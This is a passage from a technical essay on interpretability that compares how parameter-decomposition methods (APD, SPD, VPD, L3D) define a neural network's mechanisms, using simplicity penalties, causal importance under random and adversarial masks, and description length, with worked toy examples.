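VPD also adds a penalty of one unit each time the network needs a piece, and weights the frequency penalty half as much. With those weights, splitting one piece into two equally used ones lowers the total penalty even if they overlap a little, as long as the network needs both on fewer than about 80 of the 1,000 tokens.

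Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely because it worked in trials, but they also give a reason for the logarithm. Suppose we store each number in a subcomponent to b bits of precision, so that rounding shifts the subcomponent by roughly 2⁻ᵇ. If the damage on each token where the subcomponent is needed grows with the square of the shift, the total damage is proportional to s × 2⁻²ᵇ. To keep the total below a fixed limit, b must grow as ½ log₂ s. A subcomponent that is needed twice as often therefore requires half a bit more precision per number, and in that sense takes longer to describe.

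The penalty has not removed all the mixing. In the finished decomposition, a subcomponent that helps the model predict "her" after "The princess lost" responds to female names and text about women, but also to a range of other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as apparently polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things.

The penalty likely works less well for rare circuits. A training batch holds 32,768 tokens, while the rarest subcomponents that the researchers count as in use may matter only about once in a million tokens, or once in 30 batches. Two circuits that rare will almost never be used in the same batch. The formula counts tokens within a batch, so the penalty is nearly the same whether the two circuits are merged or separate.

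Common circuits raise the opposite worry, that the penalty will split what looks like one mechanism. A piece might detect weekdays by reading five directions, one for each day from Monday to Friday, and writing "weekday" whenever any of them is present. If the five directions are perpendicular and each day comes up 200 times, splitting the piece into five cuts the penalty from 9,967 to 7,651. Algebraically this is the ping-pong case again, with a shared write direction and separate read directions. Yet many people would call the weekday detector one mechanism and the ping-pong group eight mechanisms. Any positive weight on the frequency penalty gives five weekday mechanisms, and without that penalty one piece and five score the same.

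Bushnaq and colleagues regard both rank and frequency as stand-ins for simplicity, but have no reason to think they are the best ones. They say that finding a general measure of the simplicity of a subcomponent's computation remains an open problem.

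## Is a mechanism what cannot be removed on the inputs that use it?

Measures of simplicity did not settle how many mechanisms the weekday detector has. Another definition puts pieces of the network in the same mechanism if the network uses them on the same inputs. The network uses a piece on an input if removing the piece on that input would change the output.

Someone who has never seen a bicycle could find out which parts belong together by riding it in every situation it meets, removing one part at a time and checking whether the ride changes. Removing the brake lever, the cable or the pads changes the ride only when the rider brakes, so these parts belong together, although the lever is on the handlebar and the pads are at the wheel. Nobody has to name braking as a task beforehand. But the grouping depends on the rides. If the rider only ever changes gear while braking, the test groups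 the gear lever with the brake.

In the pentagon network, the piece of W that reads input 2 and the piece of Wᵀ that writes output 2 both matter when input 2 is on alone, so they form one mechanism on that input. But when inputs 1 and 3 are on and the network wrongly produces output 2, only the writing piece matters. Removing it would remove the error, which counts as changing the output because the definition concerns what the network's output depends on, whether or not that output is right.

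A subcomponent can also respond strongly to an input without being needed there. The query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems" responds strongly to them almost everywhere. But Bushnaq and colleagues found that the model mostly needs it when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, and can usually do without it after "she" or "they". A query affects attention only if some earlier token supplies a matching key.

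### Gradients instead of removal

An exact test would try every combination of removals, and 30 components have over a billion. Braun and colleagues considered this infeasible, so APD estimates each component's influence from gradients. A gradient measures how much a slight change in each weight would change an output.

APD keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring components for each batch of inputs. With 100 inputs and an average of one component each, it makes 100 selections in total, so one input can have two components only if another has none. Whether a component counts as used therefore depends on how it ranks against the others, not only on what would happen without it.

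Gradients can also miss a piece entirely. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives +2 from piece A and −3 from piece B. The total is −1, so the neuron outputs 0. A slight change to either piece leaves the output at 0, so both gradients are zero. But removing B raises the output to 2, so the network needs B here to keep the neuron silent.

One can instead accept small changes as the definition, and not treat them as a stand-in for removal. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, did this with a method they call L3D. They take the network's output on one input, pick its output on another input at random as a reference, and measure how far apart the two are. The gradient of that distance is a vector in parameter space. It shows which changes to the weights would move the output towards the reference or away from it. L3D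 learns a set of low-rank directions, a few of which should be enough to reproduce the gradient for any such pair:

∇D ≈ V_out Λ V_in ∇D.

Here D is the distance and ∇D is its gradient. V_in turns the gradient into one score per direction, Λ keeps the largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and V_out turns the remaining scores back into a vector in parameter space. The user chooses what fraction of the scores to keep.

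On the pentagon network, L3D found five directions, one for each input, each covering that input's weights in both matrices. This is because when only input 1 is on, only output 1 is above zero, and the ReLUs block the gradient from the other four outputs, leaving a gradient along w₁ in both matrices. When inputs 1 and 2 are on together, the gradient in each matrix mixes w₁ with w₂, and the five directions can't reproduce the mixture exactly. Chrisman and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 19%, which they relate to this kind of interference. They found that moving the weights along one direction mainly affected inputs with the matching feature on, and that moving them far enough switched the computation off, but they warn that switching one off is less straightforward in more complicated networks.

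L3D would count differently from a method based on removal. It would give piece B no role on the input where B silences the neuron. It could also give a role to a weight of zero, which can't be removed but can have a nonzero gradient because raising it would change the output. L3D's directions don't have to sum to the network's weights, and a direction and its opposite are equally good answers. A mechanism in this sense is a way of changing the network's behaviour on some inputs and not others, rather than a part of the network. That may be what someone who wants to edit a network needs.

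Experiments are needed to show how often the two approaches disagree in practice. Chrisman and two colleagues rely on the observation that, in current large models, local estimates often predict the effects of bigger changes well. Two months later, two of the three argued in the SPD paper that gradient-based estimates are often poor approximations of causal importance and sometimes fail basic sanity checks.

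### Learned importance and random masks

SPD goes back to removal. For each subcomponent c and input x, it assigns a causal importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that we should be able to remove any amount of the subcomponent without changing the output, and a value of 1 means that we can't remove any of it. To test these values, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each subcomponent by a mask

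m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c,

where r_c can be any number from 0 to 1. If g_c is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. If g_c is 0.4, the mask lies between 0.4 and 1, and r_c = 0.5 gives 0.7. If g_c is 1, the mask is always 1. The masked pieces add up to a new matrix,

W′(r) = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_C u_C v_Cᵀ.

The importance values are acceptable only if the network gives nearly the same output with W′(r) as with W for every possible r. There are infinitely many, so SPD draws r at random and trains on the masked reconstruction loss, which is the average over inputs of

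D( f(x | W), f(x | W′(r)) ).

Here f(x | W) is the network's output on x with weights W, and D measures how much two outputs differ. For language models, D is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. One random draw per training step was enough.

If every importance were 1, nothing would be removed and this loss would be close to zero. SPD therefore adds a penalty, the sum of g_c^p over all subcomponents, for some positive exponent p. Training lowers each importance until removing more of the subcomponent would increase this loss too much.

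A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, predicts the importances, which are not measured directly. In SPD, each subcomponent has its own tiny predictor, which receives only the single number that the subcomponent reads from its input. VPD uses one predictor for all the subcomponents, an eight-layer transformer that takes in the activations feeding all 24 matrices. Going by its published dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. A predictor that size could do part of the model's computation just by choosing which subcomponents to switch on, which is a good reason not to use the importances themselves as masks.

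The definition has trouble with backups. Suppose that A and B each add 1 to a total, and later layers cap the total at 1. We can remove either piece but not both. Neither is indispensable, yet one has to stay. Importances of 1 and 0 pass the test, and so do 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5. The penalty has to decide between them. With p = 2, two halves cost 0.5 and a single 1 costs 1, so the halves win. With p = 0.4 the halves cost 1.52 and the single 1 wins. VPD lowers p from 2 to 0.4 during training, so it should end up counting one of the two pieces as used and the other as idle, and which one is arbitrary. (L3D would count neither, since no small change to A or B affects the output.)

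### Why removing all the unused pieces together is not enough

A simpler test would be to remove everything marked as unused all at once and compare the output with the original. This checks only the mask setting where every r is zero, and several bad decompositions pass it.

Suppose piece A raises the model's score for some word by 3 and piece B lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so we can call both unused under the simple test. But removing A alone lowers the score by 3. With masks m_A and m_B, the pair contributes 3(m_A − m_B), which is zero only when the masks are equal. If every combination of removals has to be harmless, both pieces must have an importance of 1.

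This verdict depends on what we treat as one piece. If we join A and B into one component with one mask, they always cancel, so the component is removable on this input. Two pieces can therefore each count as used on an input where the component they form does not. The grouping rule could require us to join them, because the network uses them on the same inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that masking rank-one pieces separately is stricter than masking the finished components, and they don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

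Their main counterexample is a lookup table. For each training input, we invent a component that gives the right output on that input, and mark it as used only there. One more component, never marked as used, makes up the difference between these components and the real weights. We can do this without looking inside the network.

For example, a network with a single weight might compute 3x and have ten training inputs, none of them zero. The table splits that weight into ten components of 3 and an eleventh of −27, which sum to 3. Each input uses one of the components of 3, and the output is exactly right when we remove all the others. By this account, the network has ten mechanisms and a single weight. But if we leave a second component of 3 on, the output becomes 6x, and with all ten on it is 30x. The requirement that every combination of unused components be harmless to remove rules out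 the table but allows the obvious answer, a single component of 3 that every nonzero input uses.

A subtler imitation than the table concerns the identity matrix inserted into the pentagon network. This matrix really needs two perpendicular pieces on most inputs, but we can replace them with a ring of five pieces, wᵢwᵢᵀ, each of which reads one of the pentagon's directions and writes the same direction back. When input 1 is on, its piece returns w₁ exactly, so we mark only that piece as used. The five pieces sum to 2.5 times the identity, so we add a leftover of −1.5 times the identity to correct the total, and we never mark this leftover as used.

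When two inputs are on at equal strength, the ring needs one piece and the correct division needs two, so a penalty on the number of used pieces would favour the ring. One piece is enough because the sum of the two inputs always lies along the line of one of the five directions. For inputs 1 and 2, we have to keep the piece for input 4. That piece is not part of how the network handles inputs 1 and 2, so the ring's success here comes from whatever chooses the piece.

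The ring fails when we leave other pieces in place. If only input 1 is on but the piece for input 2 remains, the hidden vector becomes 13% too long and turns by 15 degrees. With unit vectors and the bias of −0.31, the outputs are (0.79, 0.31, 0, 0, 0) instead of (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0), so output 2 comes on by mistake. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same failure for any mechanism that reads a two-dimensional space, if a method splits it into many narrow pieces.

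Requiring every combination also lets us merge explanations of single inputs. Suppose one set of pieces explains the network on input x₁ and another set explains it on x₂. If we keep both sets, the network should still give the right output on each input, because any extra pieces are unused on that input. In the lookup table, merging the explanations of two inputs gives 6x on each, which is wrong for both.

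### Masks chosen by an adversary

Random masks easily expose the lookup table and the ring because most settings break them, but a rare bad setting is harder to find. Suppose the predictor marks 100 pieces as unused, of which 50 each add 0.1 to some score and 50 each subtract 0.1. Random masks typically shift the score by about 0.3, but keeping all the pieces that add and removing all the ones that subtract raises it by 5.

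VPD searches for such settings by starting from some choice of r and following the gradient of the reconstruction loss uphill, keeping each r between 0 and 1. The resulting masks are called adversarial because they are meant to raise the loss as much as the importance values allow. During training, VPD gives random and adversarial masks equal weight. The search takes three steps on each batch, and the next batch starts from the resulting values of r.

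When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they start the adversary from scratch and make it use the same settings for every input in the batch, so that it finds systematic faults rather than small coincidences on one input. How much robustness to require is unsettled, and a long enough search breaks even their published decomposition. But they found that decompositions trained without an adversary were much more fragile, with some permitted masks giving results worse than chance.

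In a real model, "without changing the output" can only mean "without changing it much". The language model's prediction loss rises from 2.71 to 2.84 under random masks, and to 2.94 if we keep every subcomponent with an importance above zero and remove the rest. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute. The subcomponents that VPD calls unused therefore contribute something together.

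### Six subcomponents or 150?

The choice of masks strongly affects which mechanisms one finds. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model assigned "her" a probability of 0.586. They then froze the subcomponents and learned new importance values for this one prediction, keeping as few subcomponents as possible while making "her" likely.

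They first used the importances as the masks, so that subcomponents outside the chosen set were removed entirely. This left six subcomponents in two paths that are easy to interpret. Four of them carry something like femaleness from "princess" to "lost", through the first layer's MLP and the last layer's attention. The other two, in the third layer's MLP, respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The paths seem real, since removing the last subcomponent of the femaleness path from the full model changes its top prediction from "her" to "his". The six subcomponents also predict "her" for "The lady lost her crown" when the rest are removed, though only with a probability of 0.275 under random masks.

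When the researchers instead trained the importances against random and adversarial masks together, 150 subcomponents remained. The probabilities of "her" were as follows:

| Subcomponents kept | All others removed | Random masks on the others | Adversarial masks on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | under 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Judged by the first two columns, six subcomponents make the prediction better than the whole model does, but adversarial masks nearly eliminate it. Training against random masks alone did not help. It produced a set of 14 subcomponents whose prediction also fell below 0.0005.

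Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents make "her" likely but don't suppress the parts of the model that would predict other words. When everything else is removed, there are no such parts left to suppress. But the adversary can keep those parts and remove whatever normally suppresses them, which is like removing piece B from the silent neuron and leaving A.

A second case supports this explanation. Given "<u, v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Simple masking finds a set of 14 subcomponents for this prediction, and adversarial pruning finds 158. The larger set includes five subcomponents that write the output of the second layer's attention at "v". Removing these five from the full model cuts the probability to 0.015. Removing them from the set of 158 cuts it to 0.021 under adversarial masks, but the probability is about 1.000 when everything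 outside the set is removed too. The five therefore seem dispensable under simple masking, although the full model depends on them. This is stronger evidence than the princess table because it checks both kinds of mask against an ordinary removal from the full model.

There are three reasons to be cautious about the princess numbers. The pruning rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match to the model's own 0.586, so by a strict reading of the definition both sets change the output. With a single sentence, the adversary can also fit its masks to that sentence, which is the kind of tuning that Bushnaq and colleagues try to prevent elsewhere. And only the set of 150 was trained against an adversary. Even that set may be too small, because the researchers take the fall to 0.443 as a sign that it still leaves out part of the computation.

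They conclude more broadly that the same fault probably affects any search for circuits that relies on masks without an adversary, which would include a large share of the published work. They infer this from a few prompts in one small model and did not rerun other groups' circuits. There is some reason to believe it, because many of those studies keep a chosen set and switch off everything else together, so they check only one combination of removals, although they often use average activations in place of zeros. Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons for verb agreement passed a test of this kind. In a different test, ablating those neurons nearly abolished the model's preference. The adversarial result gives no reason to doubt that second finding, but it does cast doubt on the claim that a small set which can reproduce an output contains everything the network uses to produce it.

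Even a perfect test of which subcomponents the network uses on each input would not settle how to group them into mechanisms. Adversarial pruning keeps 160 subcomponents for "The prince lost his crown" and 150 for the princess sentence, and 95 of these are in both sets at the same positions in the sentence. The two sets share the path from the verb but not the path that carries femaleness. If subcomponents belong together only when the network uses them on exactly the same inputs, nearly every subcomponent is probably a mechanism by itself. If a large overlap in inputs is enough, predicting a pronoun could take one mechanism or dozens, depending on how much overlap we require.

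## Is a mechanism the unit that gives the shortest description?

It would be better to calculate how much two subcomponents must overlap to count as one mechanism than to pick a percentage. The calculation would minimize a quantity that increases both when we lump too much together and when we split too finely. Description length is the main candidate for that quantity.

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model of some data is the one that lets us describe the data in the fewest bits. The total normally includes the bits for the model and the bits for the data given the model. Suppose a list has 1,000 ones and zeros, 900 of them ones. Writing it out takes 1,000 bits. If we first use 10 bits to record the number of ones, a code designed for that number can describe the list in about 470 more. We could also choose a model that spells out the whole list, but that model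 would itself take 1,000 bits, so the description would be no shorter than the list.

Braun and colleagues think it reasonable to define a network's mechanisms as the components that minimise the total description length of its behaviour, per data point, over the training dataset. They point out that a neuron-by-neuron account would be perfectly accurate but longer than necessary. To apply their definition, we need to choose a code, a dataset and exactly what to describe, and the number of mechanisms can change with any of these choices.

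### Counting bits per data point

Braun and colleagues begin with rank-one components, each in a single matrix. They want to state how much each of the *C* components affects the output for a given input, using *a* bits per value. A dense code lists all *C* values and takes *Ca* bits. A sparse code lists only the components that have an effect, but each one takes an extra log₂ *C* bits to identify.

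The language model that VPD decomposed has 9,972 subcomponents in use overall, and an average token needs 205 of them. With a = 8, the dense code takes about 80,000 bits per token, while the sparse code takes 205 × (13.3 + 8), or about 4,400 bits.

Now suppose that two rank-one pieces are always active together. As separate components they cost 2 log₂ C + 2a bits. If we treat them as one component of rank two, a single name covers both, and the cost is log₂ C + 2a. Allowing such mergers gives the general formula

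L(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) (log₂ C + a · rank_c),

where s_c(x) is 1 if component c is active on x and 0 otherwise, and rank_c is its total rank over all the weight matrices. This one cost yields two of APD's requirements, since the names make it expensive to use many components and the rank makes it expensive to use complicated ones. Parameter faithfulness does not follow from it, so Braun and colleagues add that separately.

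The value of a controls how readily pieces merge. Whenever the network uses any piece of a merged component, the ranks of all its pieces count toward the description length, weighted by a, so a large value discourages merging. As a grows without limit, every component has rank one. At a = 0, rank adds nothing to the description length, so everything merges and the only mechanism is the whole network. Braun and colleagues therefore treat a as the resolution of the decomposition.

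### The pentagon in bits

We can apply the formula to the matrix W of the five-input network. If we merge the horizontal and vertical pieces of the two-piece division into a single component of rank two, identifying it takes log₂ 1 = 0 bits, so the description takes 2a bits whenever any input is on. In the five-piece division, the description takes a + log₂ 5 bits, or about a + 2.32, when only one input is on. Five mechanisms therefore give a shorter description than one rank-two mechanism only if a is more than about 2.32 bits.

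When two inputs are on, the five-piece division takes 2a + 4.64 bits and the other still takes 2a. Since there are only ten possible pairs, a more efficient code could name the pair in 3.32 bits instead of 4.64, but the five-piece division would still give the longer description for any value of a.

So the total depends on how often inputs coincide. Keep the weights fixed and let each input be on independently of the others:

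| How often each input is on | Five pieces are shorter if a exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.42 |
| 5% | 2.87 |
| 20% | 6.74 |
| 30% | 21.3 |
| 36% or more | never |

This is only an illustration, and it leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, the list of pieces that the names refer to. Each piece of W consists of seven numbers, so five pieces need 21 more numbers than two, which is 336 bits at 16 bits per number. With a = 8 and inputs on 5% of the time, the five-piece division saves about one bit per data point, so it gives the shorter total description after about 320 data points.

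Bushnaq and colleagues leave the dictionary out of the description length in VPD because it is described only once, so its share becomes negligible on a large dataset. That is fair if the dictionary stays the same size while the data grow. But a lookup table with one component for each of the roughly 13 billion tokens VPD saw in training would grow with the data. On a single token each weight matrix receives a single vector, so one rank-one piece per matrix is enough to produce the right result. With 24 matrices, the table needs 24a bits plus 34 to name the component, or about 226 bits per token when a = 8, compared with 4,400 for the real decomposition.

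The table easily gives the shortest description unless we also count the dictionary, to which it adds about 885,000 bits for every token. In APD and VPD, the previous section's removal test rules the table out, as it did the table for ten inputs. (Braun and colleagues also expect fewer components than parameters, which would exclude a table this large, but they take that from the theory of superposition.) The shortest description therefore can't replace the causal definition here, because we need the causal definition to know which components are active.

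### From the ideal cost to a trainable one

APD never minimises this cost directly, because the number of active components, like rank, comes only in whole numbers.

Braun and colleagues first write the ideal loss as a sum of three terms: the error in reproducing the weights, the number of active components times β, and their total rank times a. The derivation multiplies the number of active components by log₂ C, but the loss replaces log₂ C with β, which the user can set freely. The weight given to naming components relative to their rank therefore no longer comes from a code.

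They then replace both counts with the substitutes described earlier: a fixed number of components with the largest estimated effects, and the smooth penalty on singular values. Computing singular values at every step would be slow, so they store each component as a sum of outer products uvᵀ and penalise the lengths of those products instead. They also tried penalising the estimated effects directly, which worked less well in early trials for reasons they don't know.

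A few components might produce the right output through the wrong computation, so the method sometimes also trains the hidden activations to match the original network's. The paper avoids requiring a match everywhere, because a decomposition shouldn't have to reproduce interference that a later nonlinear step removes. It describes how closely to match the activations as an open problem.

After these substitutions, no term in the training loss measures description length in bits. The user chooses how many components are active on average, which the definition was supposed to determine. When APD recovers the known mechanisms of a toy model, the result is evidence for the substitutes, but only indirect evidence that a network's mechanisms are the units of its shortest description.

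### Grouping subcomponents

VPD uses description length more literally, in the step that groups finished subcomponents into parameter components. For k groups, the cost is

Σ_i s_i (log₂ k + α r_i),

where s_i is the number of tokens on which the network uses group i, r_i is the number of subcomponents in the group, and α is a setting that the user chooses. A group counts as used whenever any of its members has a causal importance above 0.01.

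The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group. At each step it ranks all possible mergers by how much they would reduce the description length and picks one at random, strongly favoring the best. It picks the top merger about 18% of the time and one of the top five 63% of the time. This randomness helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice. Once only one group is left, Bushnaq and colleagues go back to the point where mergers stopped reducing the description length.

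Suppose that the network uses subcomponents A and B equally often, and that a fraction q of the tokens that use A also use B. If A is used s times, keeping the two apart costs 2s(log₂ k + α). A merged group is in use on s(2 − q) tokens and costs s(2 − q)(log₂ k + 2α). Merging is therefore cheaper when

α < q/(1 − q) × (log₂ k)/2.

(Their printed formula for a merger counts the tokens that use both groups. The threshold follows only if we count the tokens that use either, which fits their definition of when a group is used.) With 10,000 groups, the thresholds are as follows:

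| Overlap q | Merging shortens the description if α is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.6 |
| 90% | 60 |
| 99% | 658 |

This calculation turns α, a number of bits, into a required overlap, but the result depends on what α measures. If α is the precision of a single score, as a was in APD's derivation, 8 bits would be a natural choice and an overlap of 55% would be enough to merge. If α is the number of bits needed to send the piece itself, it is 24,576 for a subcomponent of a 768 × 768 matrix, which has 1,536 numbers at 16 bits each. The required overlap is then 99.97%, and hardly anything would merge.

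Bushnaq and colleagues use neither figure. They treat α as an expression of how much we care about keeping the explanation of each data point short, and they offer the threshold as a guide to choosing α. In practice, someone still has to pick the percentage of overlap that seems right and work back to α. They say they did not tune α very carefully.

The formula also has an apparently unintended side effect, which is that it can count two unrelated subcomponents as one mechanism. Every group has a name of the same length, so removing one group makes all the names slightly shorter. With 9,972 groups and 205 in use per token, merging any two saves about 0.03 bits per token. Suppose A and B are unrelated and the network needs each on one token in a million. After the merger, the description of every use of A must also include B, and vice versa, but at α = 8 this adds only 0.000016 bits per token,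 so the total description is still shorter.

At α = 8, the same happens to any unrelated pair in which each member is used on fewer than about one token in 540. The threshold formula doesn't show this because it treats log₂ k and log₂(k − 1) as equal. A more efficient code would give common groups short names and rare groups long ones, and would keep two equally rare, unrelated subcomponents separate whenever α is above 1. Bushnaq and colleagues describe only a few groups, such as the one for opening angle brackets, and none of these combines unrelated subcomponents in this way.

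The procedure also measures overlap only within a single token, a fault they acknowledge. Given "<u, v", the third layer uses two query subcomponents at "v" that seem to look for an opening delimiter, and four key subcomponents at "<". The model needs both the queries and the keys to move the information from "<" to "v". If the queries mattered only at the later token and the keys only at the earlier one, q would be zero, and the fact that they work together would give no reason to merge them at any α. A better code could use this connection, since a recipient who knows that the query is in use can guess that a matching key is in use at an earlier token.

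### A description of what?

Description length is not specific to weights. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to the explanations that sparse autoencoders give of a network's activations. All these methods name the active items, but they differ in what else goes into the message:

| Method | What it names | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
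| Sparse autoencoder | active features | how strongly each is active |
| APD's derivation | active components | how much each rank-one piece affects the output |
| VPD's grouping | groups in use | the numbers in their rank-one pieces |

A short description of activations can be a poor guide to the computation. In the earlier example with three colours and three shapes, a list of six separate features costs 2a + 2 log₂ 6, or 2a + 5.17 bits per object. A list of nine combinations costs only a + 3.17. Per data point, the list with a "blue square" feature always gives the shorter description, however the network itself treats colour and shape. (It stops working if the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, because one number can't convey both.)

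Rank-one pieces of the weights can't combine features so easily. A blue square and a red circle together have the same features as a blue circle and a red square. If a piece responds with 1 to the blue square and 0 to the red circle, its responses to the other two must add up to 1, so it can't respond only to blue squares. Leaving it in place when it is supposed to be unused will disturb the result unless a later nonlinear step hides the effect. This is a good reason to describe weights instead of activations.

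Even for weights, the answer depends on who receives the description. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine sending it to someone who already has the dictionary and needs only names, and to people who each see a single data point and need the actual numbers. They add the two description lengths together. In the ping-pong model, where 64 circuits merge into eight rank-one pieces, these recipients would disagree about which description is shorter. Someone with the dictionary needs 3 bits to name one of eight pieces and 6 bits to name one of 64 circuits, so the eight-piece description is shorter for them.

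Precision matters for a recipient who needs the numbers because, by the reasoning behind VPD's frequency penalty, a piece used eight times as often needs 1.5 more bits for each number. The layers are 21 neurons wide, so a piece has 42 numbers and the merged one needs 63 extra bits, far more than the 3 it saves on the name. This recipient should therefore count 64 mechanisms. Similarly, the weekday detector counts as one mechanism for a recipient who has the dictionary and five for one who doesn't.

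The main objection, which applies to both recipients, is that a short description of the parameters used on an input need not be a short description of what the network computes with them. Suppose a layer receives one number t, and its ReLU neurons apply different weights and biases to t before their outputs are added up. Both weight matrices have rank one however many neurons there are, so the description takes the same number of bits. But the output is a line with a single bend if there is one neuron, and can be a curve with thousands of bends if there are 3,072.

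Measuring description length by rank can also make a simple operation look complex. A matrix that copies 100 dimensions from one place to another has rank 100, so it takes 100a bits to describe by this measure, although "copy these 100 numbers" fully describes what it does.

Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the description length of the parameters is "merely a proxy" for that of the forward pass, the whole computation from input to output. They think a full explanation would be an algorithm that works in the same way as the network and that we could run in its place. Their circuit diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular input, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the output from a diagram alone.

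The proxy may be better than the bent curve suggests. In a preliminary analysis, they found that VPD's subcomponents tend to interact more simply at the MLP neurons than they might have. They suspect the removal test is responsible, because if many subcomponents interacted strongly, it would be hard to remove any of them safely. They call this evidence far from definitive, and it comes from a single small model. It also would not help us choose between two decompositions that both pass the removal test.

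### Defect or stated choice?

A different way of naming the pieces can change the number of mechanisms however much data we have, because the 2.32 bits for naming one of five pieces recur on every data point where an input is on. The standard answer to the worry about codes, from the general theory of description length, therefore doesn't help here. It is that switching from one universal programming language to another changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters less as the data grow.

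Dependence on the dataset is easier to defend. We could not determine the division from the pentagon's weights alone, so we had to look at actual inputs anyway. A reader may find it odd that the same matrix has five mechanisms when inputs are rare and one when they are common, but can at least see which assumption produced the change. However, averaging over data makes rare behaviour count for little. If a mechanism matters on one token in a million, making its description ten times as long as necessary barely changes the total length.

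It is also reasonable to leave α open, provided that researchers report it and try several values. Some groupings would hardly depend on it. Two perpendicular pieces of the identity matrix that are used on nearly all the same inputs will merge over a very wide range of α, which is decent evidence that they belong together. But a pair with an overlap of 50% merges at α = 6 and stays separate at α = 7, so for such a pair, a count of mechanisms means little without the value of α.

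The merging of rare, unrelated subcomponents is harder to justify, because it results from using equal-length names rather than from any view about what a mechanism is. A different code would fix this problem, but no choice of code or α would fix the bent curve, because the number of bends isn't part of the description.

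## How can a definition be tested when the true mechanisms are disputed?

Most of the objections so far came from examples small enough to work through by hand. Researchers who build decomposition methods usually test them by training a small network whose mechanisms they think they know, decomposing it, and comparing the result with the expected answer, which they call the ground truth. This test can mislead if the expected answer is wrong, and for one widely used toy network that answer is now in doubt.

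### Recovering features in superposition

For the five-input model, Braun and colleagues took the ground truth to be the division of W into five pieces that each read one input. Their grounds were that the pieces sum to W, that one piece is enough when one input is on, and that every piece has rank one. But APD's training rewards these same three properties. Finding the five pieces would therefore show that the training can reach the division that best fits APD's definition, but not that the definition is right.

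The test is still useful because methods can fail it. Braun and colleagues scored APD on two measures, and Bushnaq and colleagues later used the same measures for SPD. For each column of W, they found the component that best matches it. They then measured the cosine of the angle between the component's column and the original, and the ratio of the component's column length to the original's. A perfect score is 1 on both.

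| Toy model | Method | Direction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD found the right directions but made the components 7% to 11% too short. The components still summed to W, so the missing part of each column must have ended up in other components. APD also needed an adjustment for the five-input version, which didn't help in other settings. SPD needed less tuning and gave the same result from different random starting points.

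Both scores can be 1 even when nothing has been decomposed. If one component were the whole of W and the rest were zero, every column would match itself. Plots of the separate components rule this out here. SPD also couldn't score well this way, because the columns of a rank-one piece all lie on one line, while the pentagon's columns lie on five different lines.

### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

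The five-input model only stores features. To test their method on computation, Braun and colleagues built what they call a model of compressed computation. It has 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix gives each input its own direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. One MLP layer with 50 neurons reads the stream and adds its result, and the transpose of the random matrix then reads off 100 outputs. The network has to learn

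yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ).

The residual stream already carries xᵢ, so the layer seems to need to compute only the ReLU part, for 100 inputs with 50 neurons. It could give one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignore the rest, but the trained network had a lower error than this approach would give, and it used several neurons for each input. Braun and colleagues therefore expected 100 mechanisms, each computing one function.

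They gave APD 130 components, because some stop being used during training, and it found one for each of the 100 inputs. To check the result, they removed half of the components at random. The error usually rose only a little when they kept the components for the active inputs, but it rose a lot when they removed them. Some components also did part of the computation for a second input, so removing a supposedly unrelated component sometimes increased the error substantially.

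Like APD, SPD split the layer's input matrix by input, giving 100 subcomponents, one for each. The methods differed on the output matrix, which writes the neurons' results back to the residual stream. APD had split it into about 100 parts, one per input. SPD found 50 subcomponents that the network needs nearly all the time, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as one mechanism of rank 50.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that it was unclear at first whether SPD's or APD's answer for the output matrix was correct. The ground truth for that matrix therefore came from SPD, the method being tested. The paper argues that SPD is right and that APD's answer came from a poorly chosen number of active components. SPD's components match the original network's use of its neurons more closely, and they mix inputs less.

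The removal test also favours SPD here. A hundred parts in a 50-dimensional space must overlap, and no nonlinear function after the output matrix hides the overlap, so the matrix behaves like the identity matrix inserted into the pentagon network.

One setting in SPD controls how heavily it penalises subcomponents for being important. When Bushnaq and colleagues set it too low, several subcomponents of the input matrix served the same input. When they set it too high, the output matrix split into roughly one subcomponent per input, much as it had under APD. The masked network then reproduced the original's output poorly, which is a reason to reject the result even if the true mechanisms are unknown.

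Both groups also spread the neurons over more than one layer. With 25 neurons in each of two layers, APD again found components for the individual inputs, but more of them served two inputs at once. SPD found 100 mechanisms that each cross both layers, plus one large output mechanism. SPD's results were similar for a model with 102 inputs and three layers of 17 neurons, which was hard to decompose with APD. These results depended on the random starting point. In the two-layer model, SPD's components also made the neurons' contributions slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know why.

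### What was the toy network computing?

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) argues that this network doesn't compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons in the way it seems to. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author, also worked on APD.

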